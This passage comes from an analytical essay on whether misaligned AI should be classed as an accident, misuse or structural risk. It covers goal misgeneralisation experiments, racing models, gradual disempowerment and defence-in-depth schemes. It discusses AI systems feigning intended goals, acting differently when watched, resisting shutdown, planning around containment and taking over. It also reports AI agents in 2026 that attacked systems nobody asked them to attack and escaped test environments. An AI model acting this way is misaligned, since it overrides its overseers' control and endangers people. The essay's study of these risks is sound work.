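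The logarithms in the example meet that condition. A simple sum, x + y, would not, because every way of dividing the 100 units would be worth 100 and the system would do no harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a more realistic example, a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Since well-being is extremely hard to measure, they reward the system only for revenue and engagement quality. Total value rises for a while, levels off and then falls quickly. The same thing happens whichever two of the four they reward.

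Grace thinks that leaving out a value completely is the wrong mistake to worry about. People who argue that human values are fragile tend to imagine removing a whole component, such as the dislike of boredom, and describe the dreadful future that follows. A face without a nose also looks wrong, but AI systems that learn from many photographs hardly ever leave out the nose, and the errors they make are small. The example with x and y supports her. If the system gives x 60 per cent of the weight and y 40 per cent when it should weight them equally, it will stop at x = 60, where true value is 7.78. This is slightly below the maximum but higher than at the start.

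How reassuring this is depends on whether a system can learn values as well as it learns faces. One of Grace's readers pointed out that a system can't observe values directly and would have to infer them from behaviour, which includes people's errors. Grace herself mentions a worse possibility, that training might accidentally produce a system that understands its situation and only pretends to have the intended goal. Its real goal could then be almost anything.

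Some small errors also do more damage than a slightly wrong weight. In the main example in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent can earn a large reward for reaching its real goal, but must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. The developers' error is to use a proxy that also gives a small reward at a stage on the way, which is useful only as a means of reaching the goal. By staying at that stage, the agent can earn a twentieth of the large reward on average, which is more than it would average by going on to the goal, so it stays there.

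### When training leaves the goal open

A system can learn the wrong goal even when the reward is exactly right. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents by reinforcement learning, which strengthens actions that lead to reward. Some agents played CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. Only the coin earned a reward, and during training it was always at the far right of the level. The researchers then put the coin in random places and tested the agents without further training. The agents still got past the obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

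In every training level, "get the coin" and "go right" had led to the same reward. Training therefore gave the agents no reason to prefer getting the coin, and going right seems to have been easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent remains competent in new surroundings but appears to pursue a different goal. When an agent instead stops doing anything sensible, the only risk they see is "accidents due to incompetence". Both kinds of failure are accidents in the catalogues' broader sense, but a competent agent with the wrong goal can do more harm than an incompetent one.

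Langosco and colleagues found the same kind of failure in other games. Agents that had always found cheese in the top right corner of a maze kept going there after the researchers moved the cheese. Other agents learned to reach a yellow line. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, they chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. It is hard to call this a mistake, because their training was consistent with either colour or shape as the goal. In a third game, agents were rewarded only for opening chests, which required keys. Keys were scarce during training. When the researchers made them plentiful, the agents still tended to collect every key before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

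The problem was easier to fix in CoinRun than in the maze. When only 2 per cent of the training levels had randomly placed coins, Langosco and colleagues' agents pursued the coin far more reliably. In the replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents that had seen coins only in the rightmost fifth of a level could find them anywhere. The agent in *CoinRun* (2023), a paper with the same name as the game, learned to go for the coin by continuing to train in the new levels, without any information about reward there. In the maze, Langosco and colleagues varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner, but agents kept relying on its location until the region was quite large.

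All but one of these remedies require somebody to know what to vary. The researchers knew that the coin's position mattered because they had fixed it themselves, but nobody can list every pair of goals that happen to coincide in training on an enormous range of tasks. The most important difference may also be the hardest to include. A system whose goal is to obey and one that obeys only while people can stop it will behave identically in training, and nobody can safely tell them apart by giving them a real chance to take over.

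Agents that play CoinRun are still a long way from superintelligence. Even the agents that had never seen a misplaced coin collected it more often than an agent that couldn't see coins would have by chance, so they had learned something about the intended goal. It may also be misleading to say that such an agent has a single goal, because in Langosco and colleagues' agents the component that chose actions and the component that estimated expected reward had learned different proxies. The experiment is better evidence about how wrong goals arise than about what a powerful system would do with one. But it does show that people can reward exactly what they want and still get a competent system that pursues something else, and the accident label depends on this being possible.

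### Whether people could correct it in time

A wrong goal may do little harm if people can notice it and change it. In the example with x and y, someone who checked the true value at x = 50 could stop the system at the best possible point. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if people keep revising the proxy to suit the current state of the world, they can end up better off, at least in theory, even on pessimistic assumptions about the robot. But the system has to let them revise the proxy. A system with a long-term goal has a reason to resist, because it will achieve less of its present goal if people give it a different one. Turner and colleagues conclude that a far-sighted optimal agent would generally stop people from deactivating it if it physically could.

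The best-known argument that an AI system nobody meant to be harmful could cause a catastrophe comes from I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 about a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

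Grace's objections are most persuasive here. She points out that feedback loops can be slow, and that technology has long helped people improve technology. She also thinks that people overrate individual intelligence. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average person today can order drinks from overseas, because humans share their discoveries and build on them. The Manhattan Project needed a hundred thousand people and several years to build the atomic bomb, even with the exceptionally intelligent John von Neumann working on it. A machine somewhat cleverer than one person would therefore not outdo a whole society, especially if it had no money, rights or allies.

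However, AI systems could be numerous and connected, unlike a lone Stone Age genius. Grace guesses that they will be better than humans at coordinating and at drawing on humanity's stock of knowledge, and she thinks that systems together as capable as a million human civilisations could probably take over. Her objections are strong against a sudden takeover by one slightly superhuman machine, but weaker against a takeover by many systems that far exceed the best humans. The time it took to build those systems might still give people a chance to find and correct wrong goals.

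Grace's last objection is that the same argument would make corporations an existential threat. They pursue goals that differ from human values, seek power and do things that no individual could, yet people do not generally consider them a threat to human existence. One answer is that corporations consist of people, who restrain them to some extent. She replies that the argument should then include this, so that it applies to AI and not to corporations. That seems right, and it means that the danger depends partly on how much AI systems continue to need human cooperation. She concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but she doesn't see how anyone could come to think it overwhelmingly likely.

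### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the picture behind the fourth premise. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They call it "normal" because they see it as a tool that people can and should keep under control, without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, not because they think it unimportant. They consider the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent because it assumes that human biology fixes a level of ability for machines to overtake. In their view, what humans can do depends on their tools, including AI, so better AI also makes humans more capable.

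They also argue that powerful technology takes a long time to change the world. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a follow-up from later in 2025, describes a long chain of causes between a more capable AI and its effects on society. Companies have to turn models into products, users have to learn to use them, and organisations and laws have to adapt. In their view, the risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, which gives people many opportunities to step in. Many of the limits on an AI system's power are outside the system, so it couldn't remove them by improving its own design. For that reason they do not expect Good's feedback loop to lead to superintelligence. They add that people can control AI without aligning it, and that doing so doesn't seem particularly hard.

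If they are right, the first three premises could all be true without leading to catastrophe. Systems would sometimes have the wrong goals and cause accidents, which people would handle much as they handle accidents involving other technologies.

The argument about tools is strong because the danger depends on the gap between an AI system and the people in charge of it, and those people can use AI too. But it works only as long as they can trust the AI they use and still contribute something themselves. If they rely on one misaligned system to watch another, they may be no safer. One of Grace's readers also argued that if AI is better than a human, two AIs will beat a human working with an AI, and slow human partners will eventually get in the way.

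The argument about slow adoption is more convincing for benefits than for harms. Clinical trials can delay a new drug for years because its makers obey the law, but a system that had escaped control would not wait for approval. A system could also do damage before it goes on sale, since developers run it during training and testing. Physical obstacles could still slow a misaligned system, because it would need computers, energy and some way to act in the world, and people could make these hard to get.

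In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the field was nowhere close to AI that improves itself by automating AI research. They have since changed their emphasis. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) take that prospect seriously and plan to measure progress towards it. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still think human and organisational change will set the pace at which it transforms society. They see a growing gap between tasks whose results are easy to check, where AI has advanced rapidly, and open-ended tasks. When they tested whether leading AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers.

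The new position is based on four theses, none of which mentions superintelligence. One is that alignment is only part of a broad set of defences. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want safety to depend on every developer getting its system's goals right. They say the most neglected defence is resilience, which includes society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it.

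Resilience is a good response to any accident a society can recover from. It can't help after an existential catastrophe, so for that risk the case for treating AI as normal technology depends on whether outside limits would hold against a system trying to get around them. Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim to be certain that they would. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they present their predictions as the median outcome, which is compatible with a real chance of something far worse. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong.

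## The case for blaming negligence and competition

It is odd that anybody would build an AI that might be misaligned and cause a catastrophe nobody wants. A common explanation is that developers expect somebody else to build it if they don't, and fear that whoever stops to be careful will lose. On this view, the danger is mainly structural, meaning that it comes from incentives and competition, and people who call it an accident are focusing on the wrong cause.

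The term "structural risk" comes from Zwetsloot and Dafoe's short article on AI policy, *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019). They argue that people who sort AI risks into accidents and misuse tend to look only at the last link in a chain of causes, which is either a person who used the technology badly or a system that behaved in an unintended way. People then propose remedies that target the same link, such as ethical guidelines for engineers or punishment for culprits, although there may have been better opportunities to prevent the harm much earlier.

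One of Zwetsloot and Dafoe's examples of a structural cause is the European railway system before the First World War. Armies relied on trains to move their troops, and the timetables interlocked so tightly that a government had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. According to one prominent interpretation, this helped turn a crisis in which most governments were acting defensively into a very large war. The trains worked as their designers intended, and nobody had to misuse them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that scholars still dispute how much the railways mattered, so the example illustrates how a structural cause could work but doesn't prove that this one did.

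Their other example is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in early 2018. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that a car that braked too readily would look bad beside competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. Commentators had first blamed the car's unreliable vision system, but a better one would not have removed that pressure.

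Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest deciding where to look by asking how much the risk depended on any one person. If the harm would have been much less likely had a malicious person had different motives, or had an engineer been more careful, it makes sense to concentrate on that person. If the risk would have stayed about the same whatever any one person did, the situation needs to change. They compare this second case to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

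The test is harder to apply to Uber than to an avalanche, because another engineer with the same boss and the same competitors might have switched off the brake or might have refused. Incentives made switching it off more likely, but the engineers still had to decide to do it. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a later explanation of the idea, classes the crash as partly structural and partly an accident, because the engineers showed some incompetence. One reader disputed this classification, arguing that the engineers must have realised they were probably making the car less safe and had put its appearance first.

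### Krueger's objection to both words

Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted the discussion of accidents and misuse to include structural causes. Krueger goes further and thinks the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, as it is with climate change. He objects that "accident" suggests an unpredictable event, whereas this risk is painfully obvious and developers have not taken it seriously enough. "Misuse" suggests a supervillain or an extremist who sets out to destroy the world. The two words leave out the more ordinary cause Krueger expects, which is that most people are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk of catastrophe in return for a large personal benefit.

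Economists call harm that falls on other people an externality. Suppose the heads of a company believe their next AI system has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone and a good chance of making them extremely rich. They will take into account their own deaths and probably those of their families. But about eight billion other people face the same risk, and most have no share in the profits or say in the decision. A gamble that is terrible for the world can therefore still appeal to the people taking it. Krueger expects developers to be negligent in this way with any technology that can do great harm to others, unless regulation stops them.

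Responsibility for AI risk is more concentrated than the comparison with climate change suggests. Billions of people burn fossil fuels, and hardly any of them could make a noticeable difference by stopping. Only a few companies build the most advanced AI systems, and a single chief executive's decisions can matter a great deal. AI developers also have a selfish reason for caution, though perhaps not a strong enough one, because they would not escape human extinction, whereas a rich polluter can hope to escape the worst effects of a warmer climate.

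Several people replied that Krueger had misread the word "accident". John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, usually associates it with a painfully obvious risk that people failed to reduce. He thinks industrial accidents tend to happen this way, and the earlier examples of Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX support him. Another participant, Seb Farquhar, thought Wentworth and Krueger could both be right about the facts. A company can cause a disaster through negligence without intending it, and Farquhar would place such a disaster between accident and misuse.

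Rohin Shah thought the complaint about responsibility applied to "structural" instead, because that word suggests that the fault was in the structure and that no particular person or organisation did anything wrong. Krueger called this a good point but still worried that "accident" makes people think developers just need to be more careful, when they have strong incentives to be less careful.

Shah's reply exposes a tension in Krueger's position. Krueger wants to hold developers responsible for a risk they know about and also to explain their behaviour by the pressure they are under. Both can be true, but the harder that pressure is to resist, the less sense it makes to call anyone negligent. One participant proposed "recklessness" instead, but Rob Bensinger pointed out that researchers who don't feel reckless at work might conclude that a warning about "recklessness risk" was meant for somebody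 else.

### The word and the causes

Part of this disagreement is about what the word "accident" means, and Steven Byrnes suggested a way to separate that part from the rest. He asked whether Krueger would still object to what people were writing if software replaced every use of "accident" with a phrase meaning, roughly, "an incident that the people who started the AI did not specifically intend or want".

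Krueger said he would, for two reasons. The first was that people who say "accident" often go on to argue as if nobody could have foreseen the result, a problem that better wording could fix. The second was that even the long phrase assumes a single AI system and a single group of people who start it, and so leaves out many of the ways things could go wrong. This second reason is about causes, so it would matter just as much if everyone agreed on the vocabulary.

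If only one team were building advanced AI, the main problem would be technical, and the team could take as long as it needed to solve it. With many teams, a method for building AI safely is not enough, because some of them may not use it. Another participant, David Johnston, concluded that solving the alignment problem would deal with accidents but not with structural risk. That seems too strong for a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Teams have a reason to skip safety measures only if the measures put them at a disadvantage. If an aligned system were as cheap and capable as a misaligned one, competition would give nobody a reason to build the misaligned one. The catastrophe therefore requires both an unsolved technical problem and a reason to go ahead without solving it.

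It is therefore hard to make sense of the claim that most of the risk is structural and not accidental. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* recommends treating structure as a perspective on any risk, including risks of accident or misuse, and asking how much a change in incentives would reduce that risk. The percentages for accident, misuse and structure then need not add up to 100, and a catalogue can list misaligned AI as an accident and still name competition as one of its main causes.

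### A race in which everyone cuts corners

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) use a simple mathematical model to show how competition could make a disaster likely even though every competitor would prefer to avoid it. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability *c* is a random number between 0 and some maximum *µ*, with all values equally likely. Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, regardless of the losers' precautions.

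A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing its own safety level while the others keep theirs.

In one example, two teams are racing with *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1, and neither knows how capable either team is. If both choose complete safety, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning and nothing goes wrong, so the race is worth 0.5 to each. If one team lowers its safety to 0.99, its chance of winning rises to about 51 per cent, and the race becomes worth 0.99 × 0.51, or about 0.505, to that team. The gain and the added risk are both tiny, but the other team has the same reason to cut its own precautions,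 and then the first team has a reason to cut a little more.

The teams stop cutting safety at *s* = 0.5. Lowering it by another 0.01 would still add about 0.01 to a team's chance of winning, but a win is worth only 0.5, so the gain is 0.005. The cut would also make the AI more dangerous in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, a loss of 0.01 × 0.5, which is also 0.005. The chance of disaster is then 50 per cent, and the race is worth only 0.25 to each team. Both would be better off if both had been careful, but neither gains by being careful alone.

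With *n* teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, the same reasoning gives *s* = *µ*/(*en*), or complete safety if that comes to 1 or more. Five teams would choose a safety level of only 0.2. Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when teams know their own capability, or everyone's. With *µ* = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
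|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

More teams make a disaster more likely in every row, and less enmity makes it less likely. Surprisingly, knowing the teams' capabilities makes it more likely. Suppose that two bitter rivals know that their capabilities are 0.7 and 0.6. The leader can choose a safety level of only 0.1, because its score is then 0.6, which its rival could match by abandoning all precautions. The chance of disaster is therefore 90 per cent. A leader that is far ahead can be careful, but on average the gap between two teams is only a third. Teams that don't know their capabilities can't lower their safety levels in response to a close race.

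Adding teams can lower the risk if capability matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability. In that situation only weak teams cut corners, and with more competitors the winner is less likely to be weak.

The percentages follow from numbers chosen for convenience, so they are not forecasts. The model also assumes that there is one winner, that teams know exactly how dangerous their systems are and that precautions never help a team to win. It leaves out governments, as well as near misses that might frighten everybody into slowing down. But it shows that the risk of disaster can be high even when nobody is stupid, malicious or mistaken about the odds.

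No team in the model wants the disaster, so an engineer could still call it an accident. The race explains why such an accident is likely. Technical safety work would also help. If better methods halved the speed that teams lose by taking precautions, that would have the same effect as doubling *µ*. The two teams that knew nobody's capability would then choose complete safety, even with *e* = 1.

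### Losing control without a failure

In the racing model, something eventually goes wrong with one team's AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, including Krueger, 2025) describes how people could lose control without any such event. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve human interests reasonably well partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need people to do the work and the thinking. Kulveit and colleagues think we underestimate the second reason because the systems have always needed people.

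About 60 per cent of national output in the United States has gone to labour for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of output. Businesses mostly produce what people want because people earn money by working and then spend it. If AI does the work more cheaply, most people no longer have wages to spend, and businesses have less reason to produce what people want. Companies that insist on close human supervision of AI lose to companies that don't. A government that collects most of its taxes from AI profits needs its citizens' labour and cooperation less, so it has less reason to listen to them. Companies can also use their growing wealth to influence the laws and public opinion that might have restrained them.

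Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two possible outcomes. In the milder one, people remain comfortable, perhaps living on investments or government payments, but have less and less influence over what happens. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many can't afford necessities, even though the economy is very rich. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in human extinction or something similarly bad, without anyone intending it or any AI system plotting against anyone. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* classes gradual loss of control as unintentional, and as the result of many interacting agents rather than one agent or event.

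The argument is weakest where it moves from most people losing influence to everyone losing it. If every AI system does what its owner wants, the owners still have power, and a small group of humans rules. Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI labour may be too fast, extensive and complicated for anyone to supervise, and that some systems may in effect own themselves. But a system that escapes its owner's supervision and uses resources for purposes the owner would reject is no longer clearly aligned. The most extreme version of gradual disempowerment may therefore require some misalignment.

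The scenario also takes a long time, so it depends on AI continuing to improve without a major interruption. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption they share. People would also have years to vote for higher taxes on AI companies or public ownership of them. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this would be enough, because the same competition would pressure governments, but they don't show that governments would have to give in.

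The gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe is a different danger from a misaligned superintelligence that escapes human control. It is strong evidence that accident and misuse don't cover every way AI could cause an existential catastrophe. But even if Kulveit and colleagues are completely right, it doesn't show that catalogues are wrong to classify misaligned superintelligence as an accident risk.

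### Competition in 2026

In 2026 people inside the leading AI companies publicly described their situation as a race. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement with 1,171 signatories, warned that AI might soon improve faster than people could understand or control it. It said that every company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and it asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI research. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, along with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the 2016 paper that defined AI accidents.

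On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and a group of OpenAI's agents had recently attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He committed Anthropic to letting independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to its employees'. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits on how fast they develop AI, and governments to seek agreements with authoritarian states. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day.

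Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies broke antitrust law by agreeing to slow down, and that this would make the subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Associated Press). Their evidence includes the July statement and the public replies to Amodei's essay. The plaintiffs object to companies replacing "individual accountability" with "collective restraint", but not to a company slowing down by itself.

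This is almost exactly the problem in the racing model, where a team that is careful alone falls behind, though all the teams would gain by being careful together. However, the plaintiffs reasonably worry about who would be in charge. Companies often profit from competing less, and safety would be a good excuse for doing so. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer said that AI could kill everyone if private agreements between powerful companies controlled its safety, so the two sides disagree more about whom to trust with the danger than about the danger itself. The plaintiffs also accept that companies may ask the government for regulation or for an exemption from antitrust law. Amodei had already suggested a narrow exemption for certain conversations about safety, while Altman said that companies needn't wait for an exemption before they begin. But according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic,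 OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), President Trump rejected the calls for regulation.

The events of 2026 support Krueger on one point, since a company whose chief executive has published a warning about losing control of AI could not later claim that nobody had foreseen the danger. They also support the view that competition matters, since employees of rival companies agreed that it does. But these people have an interest in the question, because an executive who says that only collective action will work has an excuse to carry on in the meantime. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) pointed out that the companies could in theory slow down at any time, and that competition and the profit motive were among the obstacles to a coordinated effort. Anthropic and OpenAI were both moving towards what might be record-breaking share offerings, although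 OpenAI said it would not go public that year while it continued its safety efforts.

The companies also took some precautions without waiting for their rivals. After Anthropic promised to admit evaluators, Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Later in September, Fortune reported that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time after its agents had again escaped a secure test environment. Companies can evidently be somewhat cautious despite competition, but admitting evaluators or pausing after an incident is a much smaller sacrifice than staying behind competitors for years.

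Amodei believes competition can even encourage caution. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that he asks new employees who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then usually become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, precautions can help a company compete, contrary to an assumption of the racing model. However, this is his account of his own company's success, and he thinks commercial competition also discourages caution.

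Independent evaluators could make an agreement to slow down more credible by giving each company some assurance that the others were keeping to it. The racing model doesn't count against this kind of openness, because the risk there rises when teams know how capable the others are, not when they know how careful the others are. Evaluators would have to report on safety without revealing how close a rival was to catching up, which may be difficult when the same tests measure both safety and capability.

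In November Amodei proposed legislation that would include limits on how fast AI systems could improve themselves. A law could bind every company in the United States without a private agreement among them, but it would not bind developers in China. Zwetsloot and Dafoe warned in 2019 that competition between countries is harder to restrain because no authority governs them.

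## The case for giving it a class of its own

Competition may explain why people build a dangerous AI system, but not what the system does afterwards. Workers cleaning up a chemical spill can predict how the chemical will flow, burn or evaporate if they know its properties. A misaligned superintelligence could predict how people would try to contain it and plan around them, and it would have a reason to stop anyone who tried to switch it off. Some writers therefore think it belongs in a class of its own, separate from accidents and from attacks by people.

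An opponent that plans also changes how well safety measures work together. Suppose a chemical plant has two safety valves, each of which fails one time in a hundred. If the failures are independent, both valves fail together only one time in 10,000, so the second valve makes a complete failure a hundred times less likely. But a saboteur who knows the plant will disable both, and then the second valve adds very little protection. An AI system working against its operators would resemble the saboteur, even though no person had directed it to do so. Testing it would also be less informative than testing a valve, because it could behave differently when it is being watched.

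### Origin, scaling and endgame

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) proposes a scheme that accounts for this difference. The scheme covers only extinction risks and assumes that humanity has three layers of defence. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience lets some people survive and rebuild if it does. Each risk gets three labels, one for how it would get past each layer.

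The label for origin depends on how many people it takes to start the catastrophe, and on what they know and want. Apart from natural risks, there are six classes:

| | Few people start it | Many people start it |
|---|---|---|
| They do not foresee the harm | Unseen | Latent |
| They foresee the harm but do not intend it | Accident | Commons |
| They intend the harm | Malicious | Conflict |

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues put the boundary between few and many at around 100,000 or a million people. Asbestos never threatened extinction, but it is an example of a latent risk because people used it widely before anyone realised that it caused disease. Failing to act together against global warming is a commons risk. If a faulty warning system led a country to launch its nuclear weapons, that would be an accident, because people already know that such systems can fail.

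The scaling label describes how the damage becomes global. An asteroid strike is "large" from the start. An epidemic is "cascading" because it grows in many moderate steps, which gives people many chances to intervene. Nuclear war has "leverage" because a few people in a chain of command can cause enormous damage in very few steps.

The endgame label describes how a catastrophe wipes out a species that lives almost everywhere. Its cause might be present everywhere, like a poison throughout the atmosphere (ubiquity), or people might carry it, like a virus (vector). The catastrophe might also make the environment unlivable (habitat) or destroy an ability that society needs in the long run (capability). Otherwise, someone or something must be deliberately trying to reach everyone, which Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call agency.

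One of their examples is an AI agent that emerges from unexpectedly rapid learning and kills humans to stop them interfering with its objectives. They label this scenario "unseen", "leverage" and "agency", and would also accept "cascading" if the AI did not owe its power to a single improvement in its algorithm. The "agency" label matters because even a terrible pandemic might miss submarine crews and isolated peoples, while an agent could work out where survivors would hide and look for them there. They label the release of an engineered virus by terrorists "vector" instead, because in the last phase the virus has to reach people without anyone directing it.

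Strictly speaking, this doesn't give misaligned AI a class of its own, because hostile aliens or a human who set out to hunt down every survivor would also be agency risks. But the three labels make it possible to describe the builders' intentions separately from the machine's goals, which isn't possible in a catalogue that puts each risk under a single heading.

### Whether the danger is still unseen

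In 2020 Cotton-Barratt and colleagues called the AI risk unseen because they knew of no machine learning algorithm that could behave that way. They use "accident" only for harm that people foresaw as possible and whose workings were partly understood. Engineers use the word more broadly, for any loss that nobody wanted.

Many more people foresee the danger now. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) compiled a database from published classifications of AI risk. One version drew on 65 classifications, 48 per cent of which mentioned AI systems pursuing their own goals in conflict with human ones. In June 2026, according to PPC Land, MIT researchers asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 categories of AI risk, and the experts estimated at least a 10 per cent probability of catastrophic outcomes for 18 of them. The study covered AI risks in general, so it is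 weaker evidence about this one.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues say a risk can still have many features of an unseen one if the people creating it are largely unaware of it, even when others know. This no longer describes the leading AI companies, whose executives and chief scientists have publicly warned about losing control. It is harder to say whether anyone understands well enough how such a catastrophe would happen. Researchers can explain how a wrong goal might arise in training, and OpenAI's agents have already escaped from test environments, but nobody has seen a system try to take over the world.

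Misaligned superintelligence has probably moved most of the way from the unseen class to the accident class. This is an inference from the definitions, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues do not make it. But they treat ignorance, knowledge and intent as points on a spectrum, so a risk can move gradually between classes.

Moving the risk from the unseen class to the accident class would affect which preventive measures make sense. Against unseen risks, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend scanning for new dangers and making sure that warnings reach decision-makers. Against accidents, they recommend failsafe designs, careful operating routines and insurance, or replacing an accident-prone technology with a safer one. Insurance suits this risk badly, since no insurer would have to pay out after human extinction. The move would change only the label for the risk's origin, so a catastrophe classed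 as an accident could still involve agency in its endgame.

### Why prevention carries most of the weight

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues calculate the probability *p* that a risk causes extinction by multiplying three probabilities:

*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*

Here *c* is the probability that a catastrophe happens, *g* is the probability that it becomes global if it happens, and *e* is the probability that it kills off humanity if it becomes global.

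Some invented numbers illustrate this. Suppose a dangerous virus has a 10 per cent chance of escaping from a laboratory and causing a catastrophe, people then have a 90 per cent chance of containing it, and a global pandemic would have a 1 per cent chance of causing extinction. Then *p* = 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or one in 10,000. Now suppose a catastrophe caused by a misaligned superintelligence is one-tenth as likely to begin, but people would have only a 10 per cent chance of stopping it at each later stage. Then *p* = 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.0081, which is 81 times higher.

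Halving any of the three probabilities halves *p*, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise comparing how many times each one can be halved. Suppose better emergency plans let people contain one more catastrophe in 20. For the laboratory virus, *g* would fall from 0.1 to 0.05 and the risk of extinction would halve. For the superintelligence, *g* would fall from 0.9 to 0.85 and the risk would fall by less than 6 per cent. By contrast, preventive measures that reduced *c* by half a percentage point would halve the risk from the superintelligence but cut the risk from the virus by only 5 per cent.

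A large asteroid strike would almost certainly become a global catastrophe, and halving a probability that close to 100 per cent may be very hard. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore argue for spending money on preventing the strike and on resilience, for example by securing food production, rather than on response. In the invented AI case, resilience is nearly as weak as response, so most of the useful work has to come before the catastrophe starts.

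The result in this example depends heavily on the two figures of 0.9, and agency is the main reason to believe them. Since *g* is the chance of failure once prevention has failed, it depends on what the first failure reveals. A system that outwits the people trying to prevent a catastrophe has shown that it can outwit people, so it is more likely to outwit those who respond, whereas a virus that gets through a torn glove is no better at resisting vaccines as a result.

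Someone who thinks AI will be a normal technology would dispute these numbers, because a system would still need computers, energy and human cooperation after it escaped. If that lowered *g* to 0.2, then *p* would be 0.0018, and strengthening the response would be much more worthwhile. Even with the original numbers, spending everything on prevention would be a mistake. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that each layer gets harder to improve once people have done the easy things, so a large budget should usually cover all three. The formula also leaves out futures in which humans survive but permanently lose control, which would still be existential catastrophes. A shelter might help people survive a takeover but not reverse it.

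If a misaligned superintelligence would be very hard to stop once it started acting, it is especially important to know how such a system comes about. This is a surprising argument for catalogues that sort risks by origin.

### Schemes that separate misalignment from accidents

Several surveys of AI risk list misaligned AI separately from accidents. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes four sources of catastrophe: malicious use (which it calls an intentional cause), an AI race (environmental or structural), organisational risks (accidental) and rogue AIs (internal). It compares organisational accidents to Chernobyl, Three Mile Island and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. A company with a poor safety culture might, for example, leak a dangerous model or silence employees who were worried about it. A rogue AI is one that people can't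 control, perhaps because it pursues a flawed objective to an extreme or because its goals have drifted.

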